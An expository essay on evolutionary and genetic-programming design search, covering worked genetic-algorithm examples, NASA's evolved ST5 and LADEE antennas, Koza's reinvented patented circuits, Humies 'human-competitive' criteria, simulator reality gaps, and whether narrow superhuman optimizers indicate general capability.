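# Superhuman narrow optimizers in engineering and what they show about general capability

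## Search, simulators and the claim of superhuman design

In automated design search, a computer program generates candidate designs, tests them, and uses the results to generate better ones. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg, among others, used simulated evolution to tune the shapes of airfoils. Since the 1990s such programs have produced antennas, electrical circuits, lenses, chip layouts, robot controllers and software. Some of these designs match or beat the work of experienced engineers. Others perform well only in the computer model used to score them, or on the laboratory bench where the search ran. Both outcomes bear on whether a machine that beats people at narrow design problems is on the way to beating them at broad ones.

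Such a program is called an optimizer. It proposes candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. The best-known kind is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland invented at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. It keeps a population of candidates, selects the better ones, and recombines and mutates them, roughly as sexual reproduction and mutation alter genomes.

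### A genetic algorithm on eight bits

Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Each candidate is a string of eight zeros and ones. Its score, or fitness, is the number of ones it contains, so the best possible string is 11111111, with a score of 8. The run starts from four random strings:

| Label | String | Score | Expected picks in four draws |
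| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2.00 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1.00 |

The average score is 12/4, or 3. To choose parents, the algorithm spins a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its score, so a string's expected number of picks is its score divided by the average. In Mitchell's example, the wheel picks B and D as the first pair of parents and B and C as the second. By chance, A leaves no offspring even though it scored higher than C.

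Each pair now has a 70% chance of crossover, in which the two strings swap everything after a random position. B and D swap after the first bit and produce 10110100 and 01101110. B and C do not cross, so their offspring are copies of them. Mutation then flips each bit with probability 0.001. In the example it flips one bit in each of two offspring, far more than that rate would normally produce in 32 bits. The new population is 10110000, 01101110, 00100000 and 01101110, with scores of 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average score has risen from 3 to 3.5.

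Selection accounts for all of that gain. The chosen parents (B twice, C and D once each) have a combined score of 16, against 12 for the starting population. Crossover leaves the total at 16, because swapping bits between two strings doesn't change their combined number of ones. Mutation then lowers it to 14 and destroys the best string. But selection alone would soon stall. None of the four starting strings has a one in the last position, so without mutation the search could never reach 11111111. Crossover can shorten the wait for a lucky mutation. For example, only D has a one in the fourth position, but a single swap between B and D after the third bit would produce 11110100, which has the first three ones from B and the fourth from D.

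A computer could score all 256 strings in this problem, so a genetic algorithm isn't needed. Mitchell gives 50 to 1,000 as the typical range for both string length and population size, and 50 to 500 or more generations for a run. A run therefore scores about 2,500 to 500,000 candidates. Even a 50-bit string has about a million billion possible values, so the search scores only a tiny fraction of them.

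### What a person supplies before the search starts

Every search of this kind has a representation, an objective, an evaluator and a budget of evaluations, and people supply all four. John Koza, the Stanford computer scientist who developed genetic programming (a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs), makes much the same point in his tutorial *Introduction to Genetic Programming* (2004). He writes that before a run, the user must choose the ingredients from which the search may build programs, the fitness measure, parameters such as population size, and the rule for stopping.

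A recent search for better ways to compute mathematical functions shows the four parts clearly. Computers cannot calculate a function such as 2^x exactly with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so they use approximations that mathematicians have refined over centuries. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2023) describes an evolutionary search at Google for better approximations.

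The representation is the way the search encodes a candidate. Here each candidate was a short program in which every line either defined a constant or applied one of the four operations. The search began with empty programs and changed them by random insertions, deletions and reconnections.

The objective is the number an optimizer is built to raise or lower (in evolutionary work, the fitness function). Real and colleagues had two objectives. They minimized the number of operations and maximized accuracy, which they measured as a = −log₁₀(E), where E is the largest relative error on the interval from 0 to 1. An error of one part in 10¹⁴ scores 14, which is roughly the number of correct significant figures.

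The evaluator is whatever computes the objective. Here it was code that ran each program on sample points and compared the answers with values from a slower, trusted method. The budget was 100 to 10,000 parallel processes running for one to four days.

The representation determines which designs the search can reach. A search restricted to spherical surfaces, for example, can never produce an aspheric lens. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, observes that many successful searches borrowed the format that engineers in the field already used. For lenses, the format had one basic instruction, which added a surface of a given curvature and material at a given distance from the last one. Using it takes no knowledge of optics beyond how to write down a lens.

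### When the evaluator is a model of the world

Real and colleagues could check their programs against mathematics. Designers of physical objects can sometimes measure each candidate directly, but building thousands is usually too slow or expensive, so they normally evaluate candidates with a simulator, a program that predicts a design's behaviour from equations and approximations. For example, the search that evolved an antenna for a NASA mission scored its candidates with antenna-simulation software.

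If one run of a simulator takes a minute, 500,000 runs take nearly a year on a single machine. To save time, engineers often use a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulator. The Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page, the running record of an annual prize for evolutionary computation, lists a 2023 entry by Nikita Starodubcev and colleagues, who designed breakwaters using deep convolutional networks as the surrogate. A surrogate adds its own error to that of the simulator, which is already an approximation.

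A proxy is an easily computed measure that the search optimizes in place of the quantity that matters. AutoNumerics-Zero uses operation count as a proxy for the speed users want. Fewer operations usually make a program faster, though how much faster depends on the chip and on the compiler that translates the program for it. When Real and colleagues optimized for one specific hardware architecture, the search found an approximation more than three times faster than the standard methods, partly because its programs triggered unusual paths through the compiler. This advantage is specific to that hardware.

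Even a carefully chosen objective leaves out some considerations. Koza remarks that a fitness measure does not generally include everything a human inventor thought about, consciously or not.

The difference between simulator and world has a name, the reality gap, and people use it in two senses. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, reserve it for the difference between the simulated and the real environment. They call the resulting difference in a controller's results the performance gap, and define it as

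G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where π is the controller and J is the total reward it can expect in each environment. The term "reality gap" from here on has the practical sense of a difference in performance. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated grasps and 60 of 100 real ones: its reality gap is 35 points. Batteries are one ordinary cause. Simulators rarely model them, so a controller may count on a torque that the motors cannot deliver once the voltage drops.

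An exploit is a candidate that scores well by using an error or omission in the evaluator. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simplified models of contact can produce spurious forces between objects. A controller that used such a force to hold an object would score well in simulation but drop the real object. The optimizer receives only the scores, so it cannot distinguish a good grip from a fault in the physics, and it does not exploit the fault intentionally. The more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find a fault that raises the score.

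Simulators are still useful. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a controller that tolerates the differences can still work outside the simulator. The same kind of search can also find useful quirks. The compiler tricks in AutoNumerics-Zero produced a real speedup because they exploited a quirk of the real machine.

### What "human-competitive" means

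Claims about evolved designs often rest on the label "human-competitive." Koza and his co-authors discussed eight criteria for the label in books published in 1999 and 2003, and a result needed to meet only one of them. Since 2004 the Humies, the annual awards whose record includes the breakwaters, have given cash prizes for human-competitive results at the main conference on evolutionary computation. At the first competition, the judges accepted 6 of 11 entries as human-competitive, and NASA's antenna shared the top award.

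The table below gives the minimum needed to meet each of the original criteria. The last column shows how many of the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 met each one, according to *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014). Most winners met several criteria.

| Criterion | The least that qualifies | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Re-creating an invention that somebody patented in the past | 10 |
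| B | Matching a result that was new when a journal published it | 20 |
| C | Matching an entry in an archive kept by an expert panel | 8 |
| D | Being publishable as new science, with no human result to beat | 29 |
| E | Matching the latest in a line of improving human solutions | 25 |
| F | Matching something that was an achievement when first discovered | 25 |
| G | Solving an indisputably difficult problem, with no human result to beat | 26 |
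| H | Holding its own in a regulated contest against people or their programs | 9 |

None of the eight criteria requires a result better than the best human one. Criterion E comes closest, but a tie is enough, and the count of 25 winners does not separate ties from improvements. Under criteria A, B and F, the human benchmark can be decades old. A 2003 list, *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, shows how modest a result could be and still earn the label. It includes a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs, and a rediscovery of the Campbell filter, an electrical circuit patented in 1917. Of the 36 results, 21 re-create previously patented inventions.

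The low bar is easier to understand as part of a sensible guard against researchers marking their own work. *Definition of “Human-Competitive”*, the web page that explains Koza's criteria, says that a result does not qualify merely because researchers in machine intelligence find it interesting. The judgement comes from outside the field, through patent examiners, journal referees or contest rules. Meeting the criteria shows that a result would have counted as an accomplishment for a person, but people may still have done better.

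The organizers have since tightened the rules. From 2026, a result must meet at least one of four criteria to qualify for the Humies: it would qualify for a patent today; a peer-reviewed journal has published it as new science on its own merits; it improves on the most recent human solution to a long-standing or previously unsolved problem; or it wins a regulated competition against human contestants or human-written programs. Re-creating an old patent or finishing in the middle of a competition's rankings no longer qualifies. But because one criterion is enough, a design can still qualify by being new enough to patent, even if it performs worse than what engineers already use.

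"Superhuman" is a stricter term, meaning better than the best known human result on the same task, under the same measure. AutoNumerics-Zero, which took the gold award in 2026, meets that standard for the exponential function. One of its programs computes 2^x to 14 significant figures in ten operations, and is more than six orders of magnitude more accurate than any previously known approximation of the same size. Few designs for physical objects allow a comparison this good. Real and colleagues tested against every established method they could identify, from Taylor series to the Remez algorithm, which minimizes the largest error. They also proved tight bounds on the error of their best programs, so the result does not depend on a simulator. They do not claim that their method beats the alternatives for every function.

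### Generality of method and generality of agent

Genetic algorithms are general in one sense. Mitchell classes them among what AI researchers call "weak methods", which work on a large variety of problems, as opposed to "strong methods" built for a particular one. Koza's tutorial lists 24 problems that he and James Rice had tackled with genetic programming by 1992, including backing up a truck, balancing a broom, compressing an image and recovering an equation from economics. By 2010 he had counted 76 human-competitive results in fields from quantum computing to software repair.

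The search method is general in that one procedure can be applied to many problems, each with its own evaluator, but each search produces a narrow result. AutoNumerics-Zero worked on six target functions, and the program it found for 2^x does not calculate logarithms. Finding a program that does requires changing the target and running the search again.

Generality of agent is the ability of a single system, produced by search or training, to handle many tasks, including tasks it was not trained on. A large language model that can both translate a letter and find the bug in a program has a good deal of it.

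It is easy to confuse a search method that works on many problems with a solution that does. Kannappan and colleagues describe research on games that might lead to a general "strategizing machine", able to evolve a winning strategy from a description of any game. Such a machine would be impressive and would remove much of the human work of setting up each search. But if it evolved a separate strategy for each game, each one might still be useless in other games.

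Koza traces the hope that search could produce general intelligence to Alan Turing, who in 1948 named evolutionary search as one of three routes to machine intelligence. A serious argument for this hope is that a generally capable agent would itself be a program, and genetic programming searches the space of programs. Evolution in nature is also a precedent. Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995) attributes much of the complexity of living things, including human intelligence, to the simple rules of variation and selection.

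Finding a broadly capable agent by search is difficult because people would have to supply a representation that can express one, a search budget large enough to find it, and an evaluator that rewards broad ability. An evaluator for lens design rewards only good lenses. In his 1950 sketch, Turing left evaluation to a person, replacing natural selection with the "judgment of the experimenter". The question for the engineering cases is whether an optimizer that gets better at designing antennas or chips thereby gains any ability outside the problem its evaluator scores.

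## An antenna evolved for a NASA mission

The antenna that shared the top Humies award in 2004 was a prototype for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission to test components for very small satellites. The mission's three identical spacecraft, each about 25 kg and 53 cm across, were to measure the Earth's magnetic field. Each needed two antennas, one on the top deck and one on the bottom. NASA hired a contractor to design them by conventional methods, while a group at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved alternatives. The evolved antenna can therefore be compared with a human design for the same job.

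### Requirements that pull against each other

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the original requirements, which were based on an orbit reaching about 35,000 km above the Earth and a 34-metre dish on the ground.

| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz |
| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
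| Gain | At least 0 dBic from 40° to 80° off the antenna's axis, in every direction around it |
| Standing wave ratio | Below 1.2 when transmitting, below 1.5 when receiving |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |
| Mass | Under 165 g |

Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in a given direction. It is measured here in dBic, relative to an imaginary antenna that radiates a circularly polarized wave equally in all directions and has a gain of 0 dBic. The electric field of a circularly polarized wave rotates as the wave travels, so the signal doesn't fade when a satellite spins. The standing wave ratio measures how much of the signal is reflected where the cable meets the antenna. The antenna reflects none of the power at a ratio of 1, just under 1% at 1.2, and 4% at 1.5.

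The hard part was combining a wide beam of circularly polarized waves with a wide range of frequencies. To produce circular polarization, an antenna must radiate two components at right angles to each other, equally strong and a quarter of a cycle apart. This is fairly easy to achieve in one direction, but ST5 needed it across a 40° band all the way round. From other angles, one component looks foreshortened and the timing between the two shifts. The timing also depends on the lengths of the wires relative to the wavelength, which is about 4.2 cm at the lower frequency and 3.5 cm at the higher one. A wire cut to suit the first is 17% too long for the second. Because an antenna cannot add power, increasing the gain in one direction also reduces it in others.

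The contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, produced a quadrifilar helix, a standard antenna type with four wires wound around a common axis. Mission managers had also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain near the horizon (2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°), and the laboratory designed the antenna for that pattern. The helix did not strictly meet the written gain requirement, but the managers accepted it.

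### Two encodings of one arm

The Ames group limited the shapes its searches could produce. From past experience with wire antennas, the engineers chose a single upright feed wire, 0.4 cm long, topped by four identical arms at 90° to one another. The search generated one arm, and the program copied it three times. The group then wrote two algorithms, which differed in how they encoded and scored the arm.

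The first algorithm, which did not allow branches, described an arm as a list of coordinates for the points where the wire bends, so an arm of four straight segments took 12 numbers. The population was 50 antennas, and half survived from each generation to the next. Mutation changed a number by a random amount, typically a tenth of its allowed range. A run stopped after 100 generations, or sooner if the scores stopped improving, so it tested at most about 2,500 new designs.

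To score a design, the program looked at every sampled direction between 40° and 80° in which the gain fell short of 3 dBic, squared the shortfall, and added up the squares for both frequencies:

F = Σ (3 − gain)², counting only directions where gain < 3 dBic

A lower F is better. Squaring makes one deep hole in the coverage raise F more than several shallow ones do. F did not include the standing wave ratio.

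The second algorithm allowed the antenna's wires to branch. Its candidates were small programs in a language modelled on LOGO, which children use to steer a drawing "turtle" around a screen. One command moved the turtle forward, laying down a wire of a given length and radius, and three others turned it about the x, y or z axis. For example, "rotate 30° about z, then go forward 1 cm" produces one straight centimetre of wire, which the program copies into the other three quadrants. The commands formed a tree, and the wire could fork wherever the tree did. The search used a population of 200.

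Its score multiplied three factors, again with lower values better:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The vswr factor is the product of the standing wave ratios at the two frequencies. The program penalized ratios above 1.25 for receiving or 1.15 for transmitting by adding twice the excess. It treated any ratio below 1.1 as 1.1, so improving the match beyond that point did not improve the score. The gain factor is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic over about 800 directions. The outlier factor is 1 plus a tenth of the number of directions in which the gain is below the 0 dBic minimum.

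Suppose an antenna has ratios of 1.1 at both frequencies but a gain of −0.5 dBic in 20 directions. Its score is 1.21 × 3 × 3, or about 10.9. Fixing ten of those directions cuts the score to 4.8, and fixing all of them cuts it to 1.21, the best possible score with those ratios. Gain above 0.5 dBic did not improve the score, so this objective did not include the managers' desired pattern. The 0.5 dBic threshold was half a decibel above the requirement to allow for errors in the simulation.

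To account for imprecise manufacturing, the group also scored each branching antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst result. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

### Simulator and budget

Both searches evaluated antennas with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4 (NEC4), an established simulator developed at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. Such a simulator divides the wires into short segments, solves for the current in all of them together, and adds up the radiation the currents produce.

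The spacecraft, 13 to 15 wavelengths across, took more computation to simulate than the antenna, so Lohn and colleagues replaced it with an infinite flat sheet of metal during the search. This misrepresents a satellite half a metre wide, but they found it accurate enough to produce several good designs. They then re-analysed those designs on a finite sheet with the size and shape of the ST5 top deck.

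Before the flight, project leader Jason Lohn said in a NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews that the software had examined "millions" of designs. The initial design process took about ten hours on 120 personal computers, or about 1,200 machine-hours. If "millions" means two million, that is roughly two seconds of machine time per design. At that speed, the group could simulate every candidate directly, without the learned surrogate models that some later designers of radio-frequency parts have used.

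### The first prototypes against the helix

The group built the best antenna from each algorithm, and the two performed very similarly. It did not try to establish which algorithm was better, or whether another search method would have done as well. In a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the branching design, called ST5-3-10, met the gain requirement, but its measured standing wave ratio was slightly above the limit. Lohn and colleagues blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once properly matched, so their description of it as "100% compliant" relied partly on a prediction.

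The evolved program for ST5-3-10 contained runs of up to a dozen rotations, although two are enough to set the angle between two wires. The antenna was also slightly difficult to make without automated machines for bending and soldering wire.

The designers' accounts differ on how the evolved antennas compared with the contractor's helix. In their Humies entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden call the antennas "comparable in performance", but also argue that theirs met the mission requirements and the contractor's did not. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) still uses "comparable", while *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) uses "outperformed".

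Both words are defensible because the two teams aimed at different targets. The evolved antenna did better on the written gain requirement and had more even coverage, with only small ripples between 40° and 80°. It was also simpler because it did without the helix's phasing circuit and matching network (the parts that split the signal among the four wires and match the antenna to its cable). The contractor had tuned the helix for high gain at 75° to 90° in the transmit band. The managers wanted this, but the branching algorithm's score did not count it.

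The evolved antenna also took less work to design and build, about three person-months for a first prototype compared with five for the helix. I would not rely on that comparison, though.

 NASA scientists had by then spent two years developing the software, according to the same announcement, though they could reuse it on later antennas.

### A new orbit and a new antenna

ST5 was meant to share a rocket with a larger satellite, but no suitable launch came up. In March 2004 NASA approved a dedicated launch on a Pegasus XL, a small rocket that could not reach the original orbit. *Space Technology 5* (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004) describes the consequences from the mission team's side. The new orbit ran over the poles at heights of 300 to 4,500 km, and its high point, where contact lasts longest, drifted over the southern hemisphere. The best-placed ground station was therefore McMurdo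 in Antarctica, which had only a 10-metre dish. The helix's gain dips sharply along its axis. It still had plenty of margin with the 34-metre dishes, but its performance would not have been acceptable with McMurdo's.

The revised specification kept the old gain requirement and added a requirement of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from the axis. ST5-3-10, which was then going through flight-qualification tests, could not meet the new requirement. Nor could any other antenna with four identical arms, because the signals from opposite arms cancel out along the axis. More generations of evolution would not have helped, because every antenna the representation could describe had this fault.

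The engineers therefore changed the representation to a single arm. They also ruled out branches because they had found branching antennas hard to build precisely enough. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, writing after the launch, also describe new scoring rules that gave each angle from the axis its own target, minimum and weight. The penalty grew by one point per decibel between the target and the minimum, and by three points per decibel below the minimum.

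At 50° from the axis, for instance, the target gain was 2 dBic, the minimum was 0 dBic, and the weight in the transmit band was 3. A gain of 1 dBic added a penalty of 1 × 3 = 3 points, and a gain of −1 dBic added (2 + 3) × 3 = 15. At 20°, where the weight was 0.4, a gain of −1 dBic added only 2 points. The satellites would spin in flight, so the engineers also replaced the outlier factor with one based on how much the gain varied around the axis.

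Within a month of the change, the group had evolved two new antennas and built and tested prototypes, according to a NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. NASA approved one of them, ST5-33-142-7, after tests at Goddard confirmed that it met the requirements. Carlisle and colleagues compare its shape to "a small tree made from a bent paper clip".

The change of orbit also led the mission team to put an evolved antenna on all three spacecraft. The team had planned to fly the antenna on only one or two, as a backup and demonstration. It expanded the plan partly because nobody had yet built the flight copies and the design could still change quickly. Redesigning the antenna in a month is impressive, but there was no human redesign to compare it with, since the mission kept the helix as it was.

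Linden and colleagues measured the efficiency of different pairs of antennas, meaning the share of supplied power they radiate, on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Two helices reached 38%, one helix with one evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. With the same supplied power, the two evolved antennas would radiate about 2.4 times as much as the two helices.

Any advantage the evolved antenna has in coverage under the new requirements is partly due to the contractor having designed the helix for the old orbit. Carlisle and colleagues attribute the evolved antenna's high efficiency to its lack of a matching network. Its wire is soldered straight to the connector above a plain aluminium plate, whereas the helix needs a printed circuit board and other components. The evolved antenna was clearly more efficient and simpler than the contractor's, but beating one human design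 does not make it superhuman.

### In orbit

The three spacecraft launched on 22 March 2006 and operated until 30 June. Each carried a helix facing south and an evolved antenna facing north. In *Space Technology 5*, a report written after the flight, Carlisle and Webb say that the evolved antennas were the first evolved hardware in space, that the mission used them extensively, and that they "performed very well". NASA's *Enabling Technologies* says on its results page that they operated "well within specification". Neither source gives gain measurements from orbit. The flight showed that the antennas worked, but the measurements in the test chamber were a closer check on the simulator.

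A later mission relied on evolved antennas more heavily. All three antennas on NASA's Lunar Atmosphere and Dust Environment Explorer (LADEE), launched in September 2013, were evolved. Two covered nearly all directions at low gain, and the third sent data faster in a narrower beam. In *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2015) report 65% more downlink coverage than the conventional antennas NASA had considered, and a 44% cost saving. These figures come from the antennas' designers, and the conventional antennas never flew.

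Tests on LADEE also measured the reality gap in space. *Comm for Small Sats* (Kuroda, Allard and colleagues, 2014) reports that in limited tests early in the flight, the actual gain patterns were slightly shifted from the modelled ones. The shift had no significant effect, largely because the radio link had so much power to spare. Engineers had designed the link for an 18-metre dish, but the mission mostly used 34-metre ones. Another version of the antenna flew on IRIS, a NASA spacecraft that also launched in 2013.

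### Why the simulation held up

Wire antennas are a favourable case for this kind of search. The equations that govern currents in metal wires have been known since the nineteenth century, and a bent wire has no friction, wear or turbulence, which are hard to simulate accurately. The ST5 antenna also fitted into a space of 2.5 cm, according to the NASA announcement. This is less than one wavelength, so an accurate calculation took little time. The main simplification was the infinite metal sheet, which the group knew about and checked for.

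The antenna's small size also made testing easier. A prototype was a piece of wire on a plate, which the group could build in days or weeks and measure in a chamber before anyone decided to fly it. If a design had scored well because of an error in NEC4, that measurement would very probably have revealed the error.

The same group also evolved an antenna element for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite. It first made about 150 evolutionary runs of up to 50,000 evaluations each. It then applied random local improvement to the best design from each run, using up to 100,000 evaluations per design, and repeated this on the best 23 designs. The three stages allowed for almost 25 million evaluations in total. The group set the gain target in the score a quarter of a decibel above the specification because, as Linden and colleagues put it, "simulation is never completely accurate".

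Only one of the 23 finalists exceeded the specification. The group tuned it in a more accurate simulator with another evolutionary search, then built it. Its measurements largely matched the simulation.

### What the engineers had to decide

None of these searches had a way to check whether its task was the right one. For ST5, people chose the basic form of the antenna and decided how much a weak signal at 50° mattered compared with one at 20°.

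The requirements followed from the choice of rocket, a rule that the satellites must fall back to Earth within 25 years, the small batteries that ruled out long periods in shadow, and the location of a dish in Antarctica. When the requirements changed, a search still running on the old score would have kept improving an antenna that the mission could no longer use. An engineer had to recognize that the four-armed design needed to be dropped.

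## Genetic programming and the reinvention of patented circuits

The branching antennas for ST5 were built by small programs that added wire piece by piece. John Koza's group had been designing analogue electrical circuits in much the same way since the mid-1990s. These circuits work with continuously varying voltages rather than ones and zeros. To design one, an engineer has to choose the parts and how they connect (the topology), then a value for each part (the sizing). Engineers often called this work an art. Koza claimed that genetic programming could do all of it, starting from a statement of what the circuit should do.

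### Growing a circuit from a wire

Genetic programming stores each candidate program as a tree, and crossover swaps branches between two parent programs. In the circuit work, each program is a set of instructions for building a circuit from an "embryo", often a single wire between the input and the output. Some instructions turn a wire into a resistor, capacitor, inductor or transistor. Others split a wire in two, in series or in parallel, or connect it to a distant point. Branches containing numbers set the component values.

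The finished circuit is a netlist, a table with one row for each component and its connections. SPICE, a circuit simulator from the University of California, Berkeley, then calculates the voltages.

A low-pass filter, which should pass low-frequency signals and block high-frequency ones, makes a simple example. The specification limits how much the output may vary across the frequencies that pass, and says how strongly the filter must suppress the rest. In a run that Koza describes, both limits matched those of a fifth-order elliptic filter, a standard design. The usual way to turn such limits into a score is to simulate the circuit at many frequencies and add up the errors:

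F = Σ w(f) × |V(f) − V_target(f)|

Here V(f) is the output voltage at frequency f, and the weight w(f) makes some errors count more than others. Errors within the permitted limits count as zero, and a lower F is better.

The best circuit in the random starting population had one capacitor, connected between the signal path and ground. A capacitor conducts better at higher frequencies, so it diverts some of the unwanted high-frequency signal to ground. Well above the cut-off, doubling the frequency only halves the output, but this was enough for selection to build on. Koza explains that the start was modest because a random circuit is unlikely to have several working parts, which would all need to be in the right places with values that suit one another.

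The best circuit of the run was a ladder of seven sections. Each had a capacitor like the first one, plus an inductor in the signal path to block high frequencies. With these 14 parts, doubling a frequency far above the cut-off reduces the output by a factor of 2¹⁴, or 16,384. The circuit is the Campbell filter of 1917, and Koza counts it as infringing the patent.

The evolved circuit uses 14 parts, but an elliptic filter, the type that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s, can meet a fifth-order specification with seven inductors and capacitors. An objective that measures only the output doesn't reward using fewer parts. A separate run produced Cauer's topology.

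### Six recent patents and one new one

In 1997, Koza, Bennett and colleagues reported eight evolved circuits, each of which had taken only one or two runs. Old filters are an easy target for sceptics, though, so the group moved on to new patents. Streeter, Keane and Koza (2003), in *Use Of Genetic Programming For Automatic Synthesis*, describe browsing patents issued since the start of 2000 for problems to attempt. The group eventually matched the functions of six patented circuits:

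| Circuit | Inventors | Patent issued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cubic function generator | Cipriani and Takeshian | 2000 |
| Variable capacitor, part analogue and part digital | Aytur | 2000 |
| Voltage-to-current converter | Ikeuchi and Tokuda | 2000 |
| Low-voltage balun | Lee | 2001 |
| High-current load | Daun-Lindberg and Miller | 2001 |
| Tunable active filter | Irvine and Kolb | 2001 |

Each run took about 80 hours on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II computers. All 11 full runs produced a satisfactory circuit, an unusually high success rate for a random search.

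Only the evolved filter infringed the patent it was meant to match. Some of the other five circuits used the inventor's principle but fell outside the wording of the patent, and others solved the problem differently. Koza's explanation is that a patent covers one solution among many, and the search isn't biased toward the one a person happened to find. These differences are good evidence that the program was not just retrieving known circuits, but they don't show that the alternatives were better.

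The group's one patent for evolved inventions, US 6,847,851, issued in January 2005, covers controllers rather than circuits. A controller adjusts the input to a machine or process to keep its output at a chosen value. The most common kind, the PID controller, responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The patent covers new rules for tuning PID controllers and three controllers of other types. Koza reports that both the new rules and the new controllers outperform the widely used Ziegler-Nichols tuning rules and the newer Åström-Hägglund ones. This is the group's strongest claim to have improved on human work, because it is based on a comparison with established methods on the same task.

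### Did more computing produce better inventions?

Koza argued that these results were routine and would keep improving as computers got faster. The table shows his group's record from 1987 to 2002.

| Computer | Period of use | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
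| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The problems also became harder, from toy exercises to twentieth-century patents and then to recent ones. The run that led to the controller patent took 28.8 days on the largest machine, where the average run took 3.4 days.

Some of these results would have been impossible on the early machines. Each of the six circuits from recent patents required about 10¹⁷ processor cycles, which would have taken the LISP machine about 127 years.

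It is harder to tell whether more computing was sufficient. The Alpha was seven times faster than the Parsytec but produced a sixth as many results, although the group used it for a shorter time. The researchers gained experience, changed their methods and chose harder problems as their machines improved, so the table cannot separate the effect of speed from that of better preparation. A better test would have run the same software on the same problems with several different amounts of computing.

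In 2010, Koza forecast that if computing capacity kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes a decade later and 48 seconds a decade after that. He expected results to become more frequent and more complex.

### What people put in

The representation probably took little work, because the netlist, like the lens format, was already standard among engineers. For the six recent patents, the group deliberately left out even elementary knowledge about circuits. Most runs began with a single wire and had no ready-made subcircuits.

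The evaluator took more work, because for each patent somebody had to decide which behaviours mattered, connect the candidate to a simulated test circuit, and combine the measurements into a score. Choosing a patented invention also removed a large uncertainty, because the inventor had already identified a useful problem and shown that it had a solution. The published accounts don't give the hours the group spent on any of this, so it is hard to judge how much engineering work the search saved.

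*Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) describes an attempt at a commercial amplifier that shows how much the objective can matter. If a score gives equal weight to gain, distortion and bias (an unwanted constant offset in the output), a plain wire scores very well because it adds no distortion or bias, even though it doesn't amplify anything. Almost any single change to the wire makes the score worse, so the search can get stuck there. The group therefore gave a large reward for the first 10 decibels of gain, which even one badly placed transistor can provide.

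The engineers also had to repair the search method. Their original function for connecting distant points in a circuit, called VIA, worked only when a program contained two matching copies. A replacement removed that requirement, but crossover tended to scramble the connections made by either function. A third version restricted connections to one branch of the program, which was too limiting. By 2004 the group had extended the third version's reach and brought back VIA alongside it, calling this "an improvement, but not a complete solution". The gains from one project to the next therefore came partly from people working out why earlier runs had performed poorly.

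### From a working simulation to a usable product

The amplifier project took the LM124, a commercial chip, as its model. Earlier evolved circuits had faced objectives with four elements at most, whereas a commercial data sheet lists a dozen or more requirements. Koza and colleagues used 16 elements, which they measured with five simulated test circuits. One element checked whether the output had the right shape, regardless of its size:

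direction cosine = ∫ d(t) g(t) dt / (‖d‖ ‖g‖)

Here d is the difference between the two inputs, g is the amplified output, and ‖d‖ and ‖g‖ are their overall sizes. A perfect copy of d scores 1, whatever its amplitude. To help the search, the group also built a differential pair, a standard first stage for amplifiers, into every candidate.

The target gain was 40 decibels, a factor of 100, while the commercial LM124 delivers 100 decibels, a factor of 100,000. In the first run, the core of the circuit appeared in generation 17, and the next hundred generations added parts that brought other measurements within their limits. The best circuit, from generation 120, met every requirement except supply current, drawing 30 milliamperes. A second run produced a circuit that failed only on bias current, with 112 nanoamperes against a limit of 80. These are respectable results for work in progress,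 but both amplifiers missed a specification much easier than the commercial one.

The circuits had also undergone only part of the testing a product needs. A real circuit must work when it is hot or cold, when its battery is low and when its components differ slightly from their nominal values. Engineers call the extreme combinations of these conditions "corners". Three temperatures, three supply voltages and three grades of component make 27 combinations. Simulating each combination in five test circuits takes 135 simulations per candidate. If each simulation took as long as one in the earlier work, an 80-hour run would take 450 days.

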